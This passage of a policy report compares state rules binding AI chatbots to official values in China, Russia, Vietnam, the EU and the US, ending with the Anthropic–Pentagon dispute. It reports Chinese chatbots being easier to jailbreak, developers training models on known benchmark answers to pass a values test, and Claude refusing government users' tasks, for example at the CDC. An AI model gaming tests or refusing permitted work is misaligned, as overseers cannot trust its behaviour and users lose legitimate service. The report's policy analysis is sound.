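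Press reports from that summer agree with this account. According to Euronews (2024), officials were checking AI models' answers about political topics and Xi Jinping at both start-ups and large companies. An employee at a Hangzhou AI company said the tests took months of trial and error, according to The Decoder's *China orders AI companies to align their models with socialist values*.

Companies also prepared far more questions than the written minimums required. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC* (2024), reported that the regulator wanted 20,000 to 70,000 questions to test whether answers were safe (10 to 35 times the minimum) and 5,000 to 10,000 questions that the model would decline (10 to 20 times the minimum). About half of the questions to be declined concerned political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. NetEase, a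 Chinese technology company that sells compliance services, recommended a lower figure of at least 5,000 to 10,000 test questions, along with a refusal rate of at least 97 per cent, because provincial regulators often wanted more than the draft standard required.

These figures may differ because practice varied by province, or because the sources described different companies. All of them predate the final standard, which kept the minimum of 2,000 questions. Whatever the reason, the published numbers are a poor guide to what a company needs for approval. If officials can ask for more than the written rule requires, a company can't prove it has done enough.

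CAICT, a research institute under the industry ministry, has its own tests. In early 2024 it developed an "AI Safety Benchmark" with 400,000 Chinese prompts, according to Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025). ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that in July 2025 the institute rated 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, and classed two as "high risk". That evaluation appears to have concerned coding, so official testing isn't only about politics. But the institute publishes most of its results without naming the models, so they are of little use to someone choosing a chatbot.

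### Suspended users and logs on devices

Providers must check what users type as well as what the model writes. They must also announce a rule for suspending users who enter illegal or "unhealthy" text many times in a row or too often in one day. The standard doesn't set the limits, but The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that services had to cut users off after three improper questions in a row or five in a day. A student who asked about the 1989 crackdown, got a refusal and rephrased the question twice would reach the three-question limit.

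A user could face more than a suspended account. Article 14 of the Measures requires a provider that discovers a user doing something illegal with its service to keep the records and report to the authorities. Whether asking a forbidden question is illegal depends on other laws and the officials who apply them. A filter can therefore help the authorities identify users, particularly where the provider has verified their names.

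The standard also covers models that run on a phone or computer. The device must check the model's output against a keyword list and update the list regularly when online. It must also keep "safety logs", which can be uploaded or exported. The standard doesn't specify what the logs contain, but if they include the user's questions, anyone who seizes the device could read them.

These rules cover only services that companies install on devices, not model weights that people download and run with other software. Woo reports that much of the censorship vanished when American researchers ran Chinese models on their own computers, although DeepSeek's R1 still censors its answers when run this way.

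### Which parts protect users

The standard gives users some protection against companies. Users can stop a provider from training on what they type, and the setting must be easy to find, for example within four clicks of the main screen. A provider needs people's consent before it trains on their personal information, with separate consent for sensitive information. Parents must be able to limit their children's use. Providers must explain a service's limitations, disclose what personal information it collects, and set deadlines for handling complaints. CSET notes that the final standard has much more detail on personal information and copyright than the draft.

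The limit on refusals also protects users from overcautious companies, at least on paper.

Chinese chatbots are also safer in some respects. Woo cites researchers outside China who found that the chatbots often produce less violent and pornographic material and are less likely to steer people towards self-harm. But Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Woo that they were easier to jailbreak than American ones in recent tests in English, so a determined user could still get dangerous information.

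Users have much less protection against the state. Article 11 of the Measures forbids providers from "illegally" handing over users' inputs, so it doesn't block lawful demands from the police. The standard requires a complaints channel but doesn't give suspended users a right to regain their accounts. People can also use that channel to complain that a chatbot has answered too freely.

### Enforcement and its swings

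CSET doubts that the stricter parts of the standard are enforceable, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly. Several Chinese lawyers told Bit Wise that the rules on tracing training data and protecting intellectual property were hard to enforce. An anonymous technology worker in Beijing suggested that companies could use forbidden data and conceal it. An inspector can ask a chatbot about Xi Jinping in a few seconds but can't easily check billions of training documents. Enforcement is therefore probably strongest on political answers at launch and weakest on the training data rules, which include several of the standard's protections for users.

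The regulator can warn a provider that breaks the Measures or order it to correct the problem. If the provider refuses, or the case is serious, the regulator can suspend the service. The figures from recent campaigns are mostly about content. *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, reports that authorities had removed more than 5.61 million items and acted against over 49,000 accounts and 2,400 websites and apps. Woo reports 960,000 items for three months of an earlier campaign. These numbers don't show how many models failed the standard's tests, and the published examples in 2026 involved impersonation and sexual material. Xinhua also reports that companies including Alibaba and ByteDance had tightened their review of training data and chatbot output.

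According to Woo's sources, Chinese officials don't want to regulate so heavily that the country falls behind in AI. They have both tightened and loosened policy. The draft standard dropped a clause from its predecessor that some people had read as a ban on foreign base models, though some Chinese lawyers interpreted it more leniently. In August 2024, the head of the internet regulator promised to make filing cheaper for companies.

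*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) argues that such swings are unavoidable. Any system that looks for threats needs a threshold for what to flag. A low threshold catches many innocent people, who become angry, while a high one misses real opponents. Better software can't remove this trade-off, because opponents are rare. If ten people in a million are threats and a system is 99 per cent accurate, it will find nearly all ten but also flag about 10,000 others. The government tightens control until it provokes a backlash, then loosens it abruptly, a cycle the paper calls "threshold whiplash".

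Their main example is the health code, a phone app used to control who could travel during the pandemic. In 2022, officials in Henan province reportedly repurposed this public health tool to confine people with a grievance, turning bank depositors' codes red to stop them from travelling to a protest. Later that year, after nationwide protests against the lockdowns, the government abandoned most of its restrictions.

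The argument applies only partly to chatbots. The standard does set a threshold for both kinds of error, and rare events cause the same problem. Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 questions are forbidden, and a model makes as many mistakes as the refusal tests allow. It would refuse 95 of the forbidden questions and 4,995 of the others, so 98 per cent of its refusals would be wrong. A real model should do better on everyday questions, because the test bank focuses on sensitive subjects.

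But a wrongly refused question is a minor annoyance compared with a wrongly assigned red code, which could keep someone at home for weeks. People are much less likely to protest over a chatbot's refusal, so the government has less reason to back down. Anastasopoulos and Lian concede that AI can filter content well when the cues are predictable, as they often are with names and dates.

The Carnegie Endowment also finds cycles in Chinese AI policy, with a crackdown from 2020 to late 2022 and looser rules until early 2025. But it links them to economic growth and the leadership's confidence in the country's technology. These factors seem to explain chatbot policy better than public anger over filtering errors does. Either way, the standard makes short-term changes easy. A company can add a few hundred keywords before the anniversary of a protest and delete them at the next weekly update, without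 retraining its model or telling its users.

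## National rules that tie AI to official values

A conformity rule is a legal requirement or incentive for AI models or their outputs to agree with official values. China makes conformity a condition for launching a public chatbot. Russia is making it a condition for state support and access to protected markets, while Vietnam relies on broad prohibitions that leave officials wide discretion in interpreting them. The European Union regulates how AI and online platforms affect society, and some critics call those rules censorship too.

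| | What the text demands | Does it bind a model's output? | Approval before release? | Cost of a breach | Court review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Agreement with Russian law and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values" | Yes, for models that seek official status | No, only before a model gets the status | No state support or access to reserved markets | On paper, but Russia left the European human rights convention in 2022 |
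| Vietnam | Lawful use, with broad bans on deception and threats to public order | Yes, through the bans | Notice for medium and high risk, plus an assessment for high risk | Suspension of the system, and liability for the company | On paper, but the Communist Party leads the courts |
| European Union | Removal of illegal content and control of systemic risks | Illegal content only; values appear as principles | Not for general-purpose models | Fines of up to 3 or 6 per cent of worldwide turnover | Yes, including review of fines |
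| China | Core socialist values | Yes | Yes, for public services | Correction orders or suspension | On paper, but the Communist Party leads the courts |
| United States | "Truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral models for federal agencies | Only in models the government buys | No | Loss of the contract | Yes |

### How Russia's bill changed

Russia's Digital Development Ministry published the first draft of its AI bill in mid-March 2026. The draft covered AI in general, including liability, copyright and individual rights. It reserved the labels "sovereign" and "national" for models developed in Russia, on Russian data and under the direction of Russian citizens and companies. It also created a stricter category of "trusted" models for government and critical infrastructure.

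One of the draft's principles was respect for "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values". A presidential decree of November 2022 lists these values, which include patriotism, the strong family and service to the fatherland, but also mercy and human rights. In theory, a model could fail the test for being too harsh on dissidents, but the test is unlikely to be used that way.

Meduza, an independent Russian news site, reported in *Russian businesses warn AI regulation bill would raise costs* that more than 150 experts commented on the draft. Rosneft, the state oil company, considered the rule on Russian training data technically unworkable because open sources held too little Russian text and the country did not yet have the necessary computing infrastructure. Russia's Chamber of Commerce and Industry and two business associations pointed out that no model then operating in Russia would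 qualify as sovereign.

The Association of European Businesses objected to the values clause, arguing that "high moral ideals" and "the primacy of the spiritual over the material" were not legal categories, so officials could not use them to decide whether a model may enter the market.

In June the government cut the bill from 21 articles to 13 and renamed it a law on "supporting" AI. Meduza's *Russia revises AI regulation bill* reports that the new version dropped the trusted category and no longer required Russian data or a staff of Russian citizens. *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Denuo, adds that the new version omits the proposed ban on cross-border AI services and the rules on liability. A presidential council on civil law had found that parts of the original bill contradicted the Civil Code.

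Companies therefore won most of the changes they needed to keep their products running, but the values clause stayed in the bill. The State Duma, the lower house, passed it in three readings on 7 and 8 July, according to Meduza's *Russia’s State Duma passes law regulating AI*. The upper house approved it on 17 July, as Interfax's *Russian Federation Council approves law on developing AI technologies* (2026) reports, and President Putin signed it on 26 July. The law took effect on 1 September 2026, but its provisions on sovereign and national models start on 1 March 2027, according to Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026).

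### What official status requires and what it is worth

A model can gain either status only if its developer is under Russian control, meaning that the Russian state or Russian citizens with no other nationality hold more than half the votes. The developer must process users' requests and store data in Russian-owned data centres in Russia. The model must also pass a check against Russian law and traditional values.

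The two categories differ mainly in how much foreign technology they allow. The developer of a sovereign model must control every stage of the work, including training, and be able to repeat it. A national model can use foreign components with an open-source licence. An IT industry source told the news outlet RBC that the model from Sberbank, a state bank, would count as sovereign and the one from Yandex, a large technology company, as national.

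The law covers general-purpose models with at least a billion parameters, which are roughly the same as weights. Kuteynikov and Popovets (2026), in *Russia’s AI Law Puts Control Ahead of Capability*, call this a relatively crude threshold and contrast it with the European Union's use of training compute. The European Commission treats 10^23 operations as a sign that a model is general-purpose. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text, and a common rule of thumb is to use 20 tokens per parameter. A model with a billion parameters would then need

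6 × 10^9 × (20 × 10^9) = 1.2 × 10^20 operations,

or about an eight-hundredth of the European figure. A single H100 chip could do this in three and a half days, at a cost of about $170. A model that small might fail the law's other criteria, such as performing intellectual tasks at a human level, but size alone will exclude very few chatbots.

Firm.One's *Закон о поддержке развития технологий ИИ* (2026), a note on competition law, explains that only models with official status as sovereign or national qualify for state support under the law, and that one stated aim of this support is to preserve traditional values. *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma* (Thotahewage and Tarasenko, 2026) lists financial help, property and guarantees among the possible forms of support. Developers of these models can also train on publicly available copyrighted works without infringing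 copyright, and may help draft ethical rules for AI.

The most valuable benefit may be a protected market, because from March 2027 the government can specify cases in which only sovereign or national models are allowed. The bill's explanatory note mentions state information systems, but Thotahewage and Tarasenko warn that the eventual list could be broader. Systems already using other models by 1 March 2027 can keep them until 1 September 2032 if they store and process their data in Russia.

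The law does not ban foreign models, and Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko has promised that businesses can choose their own technology. But the government can restrict foreign models indirectly by adding to the list of uses reserved for Russian ones. For example, a hospital could buy a foreign chatbot until the government required a Russian one for medical records.

The law is much less strict about synthetic media than about state support, for which a Russian developer needs a values certificate. Large platforms must let users label AI-generated sound and pictures, but labeling is optional, even for deepfakes.

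### Russia's values test

In August 2026, Yandex proposed a way to turn the values into a benchmark, a set of questions with reference answers. Meduza's *Yandex reportedly developed a test to measure AI’s ‘spiritual and moral values’* (2026) relays an account of a working group's discussion on 13 August. The Federal Security Service (FSB) wanted to keep the data secret so developers could not train their models specifically to pass. Business representatives replied that a secret test would be too complex and would slow development.

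A developer who knows the test questions in advance can teach a model the expected answers without changing how it behaves elsewhere. But if the questions are secret, a developer whose model fails can't tell whether the model gave a bad answer or the examiners wanted it to fail.

The ministry published draft rules for the test in late November. TV Rain's *Минцифры разработало правила проверки ИИ-моделей в России на соответствие традиционным ценностям* (2026), a report by an independent Russian television channel, describes how it would work. The Ivannikov Institute for System Programming, part of the Russian Academy of Sciences, would examine the models with federal funding. A developer would disclose its model's architecture and number of parameters, prove that the servers are in Russia, and give the institute unlimited access to the model through its programming interface. The examiners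 would compare the model's answers with reference data, partly using other neural networks as graders. They would update and publish the test tasks no more than once a year.

This looks like a compromise between the FSB and the companies. Publication would show outsiders what the state expects a chatbot to say about the family or the war in Ukraine, which is more than most censors reveal. However, "no more than once a year" sets a maximum frequency but no minimum.

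*Минцифры разработало правила регулирования и развития ИИ в России* (2026), an article in the Russian trade publication Sostav, describes the steps that would follow a passed test. The developer would apply to the ministry, which would check the documents and send them to the security agencies for approval. A government commission on digital development would then decide, and the ministry would add successful models to a public registry. A model could therefore satisfy the institute and still be rejected because a security agency objected. The ministry plans to bring most of the rules into force on 1 March 2027.

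The European businesses objected that nobody can apply "high moral ideals" as a legal standard. A benchmark avoids this objection without answering it, because somebody chooses the reference answers and a grading program compares the model's replies with them. The resulting score looks much more objective than an official's opinion. A company could ask a court to check whether the institute followed its procedure, but it would struggle to prove that the reference answer on the family was wrong.

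Putin gave the political case for the test at a Moscow conference on AI on 26 November. He warned that a model trained on alien values quietly suggests them to millions of people, according to Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *Путин указал на опасность обученной на чужих ценностях ИИ-модели* (2026). TV Rain quotes him as concluding that Russia must control the safety, quality and behaviour of its own models. His warning is reasonable, given what Waight and colleagues found about Chinese state media's influence on foreign models. But it doesn't justify a state list of correct values, since a Russian user might want protection from Russian state media too.

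Some Russian models may pass the test while still reflecting foreign values. Kuteynikov and Popovets report that Yandex used the weights of Alibaba's Qwen for one of its models, and that T-Bank and the telecoms company MTS have also built on Qwen. A Russian model could inherit Qwen's false answers about Tiananmen and still qualify as "national" if its answers about Russia were acceptable.

Russia's values clause was political from the beginning, rather than a safety mechanism repurposed later. No model has yet gone through the official procedure, so the clause's effect on what people can read is still a prediction. The examiners might apply a demanding political test, or treat the procedure as a formality that every large Russian company passes.

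### Vietnam's law and the discretion it leaves

Vietnam's National Assembly passed its Law on Artificial Intelligence on 10 December 2025, and the law took effect on 1 March 2026. It follows the EU AI Act in sorting AI systems by risk and placing heavier duties on more dangerous ones, but it leaves most of the detail to the government. MediaLaws' *Does Vietnam’s AI Law signal a new model of AI governance* counts 17 of the law's 35 articles that leave rules to later decrees.

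A company first classifies its own system as high, medium or low risk. It must notify the Ministry of Science and Technology before deploying a medium-risk or high-risk system, and high-risk systems also need a conformity assessment. This is lighter than China's filing system in one important respect, because most companies don't have to wait for an official to approve their chatbot's answers.

Politics enters Vietnam's AI law through its prohibitions. The EU Act bans specific practices, such as social scoring, in which authorities rate people by their behaviour and treat them worse for a low score. Vietnam's list includes using AI for unlawful purposes, deceiving people with deepfakes, and spreading forged material that threatens national security or public order. Two lawyers quoted in *Vietnam’s New AI Law Balances Innovation Push With Tight State Control* (Le, 2026) say this "intentional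 broadness" gives local authorities extensive enforcement powers. MediaLaws adds that the law's vague phrases become more dangerous when combined with Vietnam's cybersecurity and national security rules.

The reach of a ban on using AI unlawfully depends on what else is unlawful. Vietnam's Cybersecurity Law forbids "toxic content", a term that covers scams and immoral material as well as criticism of the state. In December 2025 a Vietnamese court sentenced Le Trung Khoa, a journalist who lives in Berlin, to 17 years in prison in his absence for posting anti-state content. The indictment cited deepfakes of Communist Party leaders. The case shows what officials may try to prevent with Vietnam's AI law, but not how they will apply it, because the law was not yet in force.

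Under the new law, an AI company could also be liable if such deepfakes lacked proper labels. Jeff Nijsse, a lecturer at RMIT University in Hanoi, told Le that systems able to make political deepfakes would need well-tested safeguards before entering the Vietnamese market. Blocking fake videos of ministers is a sensible defence against fraud, but the easiest filter to build blocks every video of a minister, including obvious satire.

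Vietnam's government and its supporters defend the law's flexibility on the grounds that technology changes faster than parliament can legislate and that a developing country can't easily afford Europe's system of assessors and technical standards. Minister Nguyen Manh Hung described the main principle as leaving final decisions on important social matters to humans. The law also gives small companies vouchers for computing power and data, and allows start-ups to be exempted from some duties. These are real advantages, though the government decides who gets the exemptions.

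### The seven systems on ethnicity and religion

Vietnam's government issued its list of high-risk AI systems on 30 June 2026, and it took effect on 15 August. Việt Nam News' *Government releases list of 'high-risk' AI systems* (2026) reports that 31 of the 46 systems concern transport. Seven concern ethnicity and religion, as many as education, healthcare and banking combined.

VGP's *Gov't promulgates list of high-risk artificial intelligence systems* (2026), from the government's news site, describes three kinds of system used in ethnic and religious affairs. The first scores and ranks applications to decide which people and regions should benefit from ethnic policies. The second automatically decides whether information about ethnicity and religion is valid. The third approves or rejects registration applications, or renews or revokes official decisions, on ethnic and religious matters.

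Much of this looks like protection for minorities. Suppose a program ranks villages for a subsidy and underrates a highland district because its records are incomplete. Families could lose help without knowing why, so a risk assessment before its use would be worthwhile. The EU also treats systems that decide who gets public benefits as high risk. A congregation that applies for registration has good reason to want a person to read its application.

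The entry on "valid" information is harder to interpret. It might refer to a clerk's tool for checking the ethnicity recorded on an identity document, but it could also cover an independent fact-checking service that judges claims about the treatment of Christians in the Central Highlands. That service would need a conformity assessment, and a ministry would know about it before the public did. Officials could use the assessment to check whether the service was accurate, or to stop it from contradicting them.

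The protective reading fits the published descriptions better, because they mostly concern automated decisions that only a state body would make. But the protection is limited, because putting a person in charge of an application doesn't help if that person has orders to refuse it. Vietnam requires religious organisations to register, and human rights groups have long reported pressure on those that worship without permission.

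None of the six groups on Vietnam's list covers policing, whereas the EU Act classes many police uses of AI as high-risk. Vietnam's only entry on litigation concerns large-scale biometric identification in civil cases. Yet MediaLaws reports that Vietnamese judicial and prosecutorial bodies have used AI since 2025 for purposes that include mapping predicted crime. Vietnam therefore regulates surgical robots more strictly than software that predicts where crime will occur.

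The list can change quickly because the prime minister can amend it and provincial authorities can propose additions. Existing systems on ethnicity and religion have until 1 March 2027 to comply, but regulators can suspend one earlier if they find a substantial risk of harm. A future version could add police tools or chatbots that discuss religion, and neither change would need a vote in the National Assembly.

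### The European Union as a contrast

The EU Act also aims to protect values, in its case fundamental rights, democracy and the rule of law, so it is reasonable to compare it with Russia's protection of the strong family. The main difference is that no European authority checks a chatbot's opinions against a list of correct answers before the chatbot can receive support or enter a market.

The Act does give officials some influence over output. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include serious harm to public health, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. A hostile official could interpret "society as a whole" very broadly. The voluntary code of practice narrows the phrase by naming four risks that signatories must always consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over AI; and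 harmful manipulation, which is the least well defined of the four and the closest to politics.

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, affects speech more directly. It requires platforms to act on content that is illegal under EU or national law. It also requires the largest platforms to assess their effects on elections and "civic discourse", including the effects of legal posts. These rules apply to chatbots built into large platforms, such as Grok in X.

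Critics of the EU's Digital Services Act argue that a company facing a fine of up to 6 per cent of its worldwide turnover will remove lawful posts to be safe. Republicans on the US House Judiciary Committee have called the law a foreign censorship threat. The American government's interest in protecting American platforms doesn't make the argument about incentives wrong.

The critics have a good example from 2024. Hours before Elon Musk interviewed Donald Trump on X, Thierry Breton, the commissioner responsible for the law, published a letter reminding Musk of his duties to limit harmful content. The European Commission said Breton had not agreed the letter's timing or wording with its president. Nobody blocked the interview, but a regulator with the power to impose large fines had written about a particular political conversation before it took place.

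European law provides ways to resist this kind of pressure. Platforms must consider freedom of expression in the same risk assessments, give users reasons for removing their posts, and let them appeal. A company can ask the EU's courts to cancel a fine. These safeguards work less well against a letter, because there is nothing to appeal until the Commission makes a formal decision.

### How a value clause becomes binding

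A clause about values can remain in a law for years without having any effect. Russia's draft rules show how a government can put such a clause into practice without forbidding any particular answer. The benchmark turns the values into questions, the certificate records that a model answered them acceptably, and the registry lets other institutions rely on that result. A procurement officer can check whether a model is on the list without ever having read the decree on traditional values.

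The test is voluntary, according to BFM.ru's *В России ИИ можно будет проверить на духовность и нравственность* (2026), but developers that pass it gain access to state support, including public contracts. A small developer with private customers might ignore the scheme, but Russia's main developers are Sberbank, T-Bank, Yandex and MTS. Kuteynikov and Popovets observe that all four depend on state licences, contracts and goodwill. These companies could lose far more than the support if they refused the test.

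Suppose a developer earns 40 per cent of its revenue from state bodies and the rest from private customers. It could sell a certified model to state bodies and a less restricted one to private customers. But it would have to train, test and update two versions, and explain to the security agencies why it was selling the public a model that might fail the values test. Using the certified version for everyone would be cheaper and safer. The condition on government contracts would then also limit what private customers could read.

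Private buyers may strengthen the effect. Denuo expects official status to open regulated industries as well as the public sector. A bank that must satisfy a state regulator could prefer a registered model even where the law allows any model, because nobody will blame the bank for choosing a government-approved one. Uncertified developers would then lose customers even if no official acted against them.

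Subsidies and certificates are dangerous when a model must express approved political opinions to qualify for them, but they are not sinister in themselves. The EU makes it easier for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act if they sign its code of practice, and governments everywhere set conditions for the products they buy. A certificate for resistance to cyberattacks could use the same institute, registry and purchasing rules as Russia's values test, and would probably be useful.

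A government that controls market access also has more influence over a developer after approval than before. Once a ministry has built its services on a certified model, removing the model from the registry would disrupt the ministry and could ruin the developer. The developer therefore has good reason to ask officials what answers they want from its next version, well before they publish new test questions.

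## Government purchasing and security powers in the United States

The federal government can influence AI companies without a law on which political opinions their chatbots may express. The United States has no such law, and courts would probably strike one down under the First Amendment. As a large customer, the government can refuse to buy models that don't meet its conditions. It can also use laws against sabotage to bar a supplier from federal contracts and from other companies' work on those contracts. The Trump administration has done both since July 2025.

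### The order on "woke AI"

On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), an order on how the government buys AI. It begins with examples of models that had put a social agenda ahead of accuracy. One changed the race or sex of the Pope, Vikings and the Founding Fathers in pictures. Another refused to make images celebrating white people's achievements but made such images for other races.

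The order allows agencies to buy only language models developed according to two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where evidence is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" forbids slanting answers towards "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless users ask for them or can readily see them.

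The order binds federal departments (including the military ones), independent agencies, and wholly owned government corporations. It doesn't bind AI companies, so a developer with no federal customers can ignore it. It also says the government should be "hesitant" to regulate models sold privately.

The neutrality principle is partly a disclosure rule because it exempts judgments that users can readily see. The order required the White House budget office to let vendors meet the disclosure part by releasing system prompts, specifications or test results. A company that openly instructed its model to use inclusive language could argue that it had complied.

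### What vendors must disclose

*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) turned the order into instructions for contracts. Russell Vought, the budget office's director, issued the guidance on 11 December 2025 and gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to change their purchasing policies.

Agencies must ask every vendor for its acceptable use policy, a summary of how the developer trained and tested the model, instructions for users, and a way for users to report answers that violate the principles. An agency can ask for more if it thinks the use requires it, including system prompts, the kinds of output that filters block, and the results of political bias tests. It can also ask about training done outside the United States and changes made to comply with another government's rules, which would help it notice a model adapted to China's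 requirements. Agencies should normally avoid demanding a model's weights.

Contracts should describe the relevant terms as material to eligibility and payment, so that an agency can end the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. Under the order, the vendor must then pay the cost of removing the model. Removing a chatbot built into a tax agency's telephone service could cost more than the vendor earned from it. Describing the terms as material may also expose vendors to liability under the False Claims Act, which allows triple damages against contractors who knowingly make false statements material to payment.

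The guidance exempts national security systems, though it encourages agencies to apply its principles to them. Mondaq's *In Bid to Ban Woke AI, White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* notes that the guidance also excludes AI that contractors use incidentally for administration. Agencies need to change existing contracts only where practicable, or before extending them. The guidance expires after two years unless the budget director renews it.

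Hickok (2026) criticises the order for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Those weaknesses also limit political interference. An American vendor mostly submits documents it has written itself, whereas Russia's draft rules would have a state-funded institute compare a model's answers with approved ones. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the order has changed any model's answers, because a vendor that adjusts its model before bidding leaves no public record.

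### Who decides what is neutral

The case for the order is that a government, like any customer, may choose what it buys, and has good reason to be selective. People who ask a federal agency's chatbot about their benefits shouldn't get the developer's politics with the answer. The neutrality principle would also forbid hidden instructions in models that agencies buy, like the one that made Grok bring up "white genocide".

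The weakness is that political appointees judge neutrality, and the order already counts some disputed ideas as DEI in AI, including "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism". Some people see both as political slogans, but researchers also study them. Suppose an employee of a health agency asks a model why black women in the United States die from pregnancy more often than white women. A truthful summary would cover studies of unequal treatment as well as studies of income, existing illness and access to care. An official could treat the mention of unequal treatment as ideology, or treat its omission as a failure of truth-seeking. The guidance has no common test for deciding such cases.

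*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), a brief from the Congressional Black Caucus Foundation, calls the order's implications for black communities "deeply concerning".

Vought's guidance repeats the order's neutrality principle but leaves out the words "such as DEI". This makes the guidance more even-handed, though the order still contains those words. The omission also shows how little a later president would need to edit to target a different view, since an order against "dogmas such as climate scepticism" could use the same contract terms, disclosures and penalties.

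The effect on private users is probably weaker than in Russia, where the main AI developers depend on the state. An American company can give federal customers their own system prompt at almost no cost, without changing the public version. If satisfying an agency meant retraining the model, the company would be more tempted to sell everyone the same version.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

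Anthropic lost its federal business over what the government could do with its model, Claude, not over Claude's political opinions. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest account of the facts.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, officials asked the company to drop its usage restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not account for what AI could do in surveillance.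 He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions, on the ground that Claude was essential to national security. Anthropic publicly refused on 26 February.

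At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" on social media and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with Anthropic.

Agencies began to comply the same day and needed no new law or court order to do so. The government's central purchasing agency suspended Anthropic's models, the personnel office blocked access to Claude, and State Department messages contained instructions to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP".

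Hegseth's announcement went further than the government later defended in court. Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War “Supply Chain Risk” Designation* reports that Justice Department lawyers told the California court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. But a contractor that had read only Hegseth's post might already have stopped using Claude altogether.

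### Two designations under two laws

The Pentagon made separate designations under two laws. Only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, can review exclusions under the 2018 law, so Anthropic filed two suits on 9 March, one there and one in another court.

| | California case | D.C. Circuit case |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of the military code, which followed concerns in Congress in 2010 about attacks on military systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
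| Whose interference counts | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Interference covered | Sabotage, malicious additions or otherwise "subvert[ing]" a system | Sabotage, malicious additions, taking data or otherwise "manipulat[ing]" a product |
| Systems protected | Sensitive national security systems | Agencies' information technology more broadly |
| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful by 2 votes to 1, 25 September 2026 |

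Anthropic had mixed results before the final rulings too. Anthropic (2026) says in its appeal brief that the California court suspended the section 3252 designation on 26 March. The D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation on 8 April. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed financial harm to a single company against judicial interference in military technology during an active conflict.

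### The retaliation argument

To prove First Amendment retaliation, a company generally has to show that its protected speech was a substantial reason for the government's action. The government can still win by proving it would have acted the same way without the speech.

Judge Lin found that Anthropic had made its case and that the government had not rebutted it. Its whole justification was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, dated 2 March, three days after Trump's and Hegseth's announcements. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. In court, the government backed away from its claim that Anthropic had a back door and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

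Distrust of Anthropic remained, and Michael linked it partly to the company's speech. Michael's memo listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the company's risk had increased.

The government also didn't act as if it feared sabotage. Hegseth had threatened to force Anthropic to keep supplying the military. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a possible contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos. Lin concluded that the administration wanted to make "a public example out of Anthropic". She also found that Hegseth had violated the procedures in section 3252 and had no authority to order contractors to boycott the company.

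Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, but punishing Anthropic beyond the loss of the contract was unlawful. Refusing to buy Claude would have ended only the Pentagon's own use of it, whereas Trump and Hegseth also tried to cut the company off from other agencies and private contractors.

### The security argument

The military needs to know that its software will work when commanders give a lawful order. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that restrictions Anthropic trains into Claude had stopped government users' tasks more than once. A dispute over whether Anthropic's terms allowed Claude to be used in an overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed.

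Anthropic replied that it had no kill switch and couldn't access a deployed model. The majority answered that Anthropic shapes each new version through training and that the Pentagon can't use systems "trapped in amber", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a news report that quotes the opinion at length. This is a better argument than the one about back doors, because even a customer that controls its own copy of a model needs replacements from the developer.

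The evidence for an immediate danger was weaker. In one incident in 2025, Claude refused requests at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but the agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. The dispute over the overseas operation began when an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's use, but Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection. The Pentagon and its cloud providers also test each version before using it. Those tests might miss a refusal that occurs only in rare circumstances, but that is true for every supplier's model.

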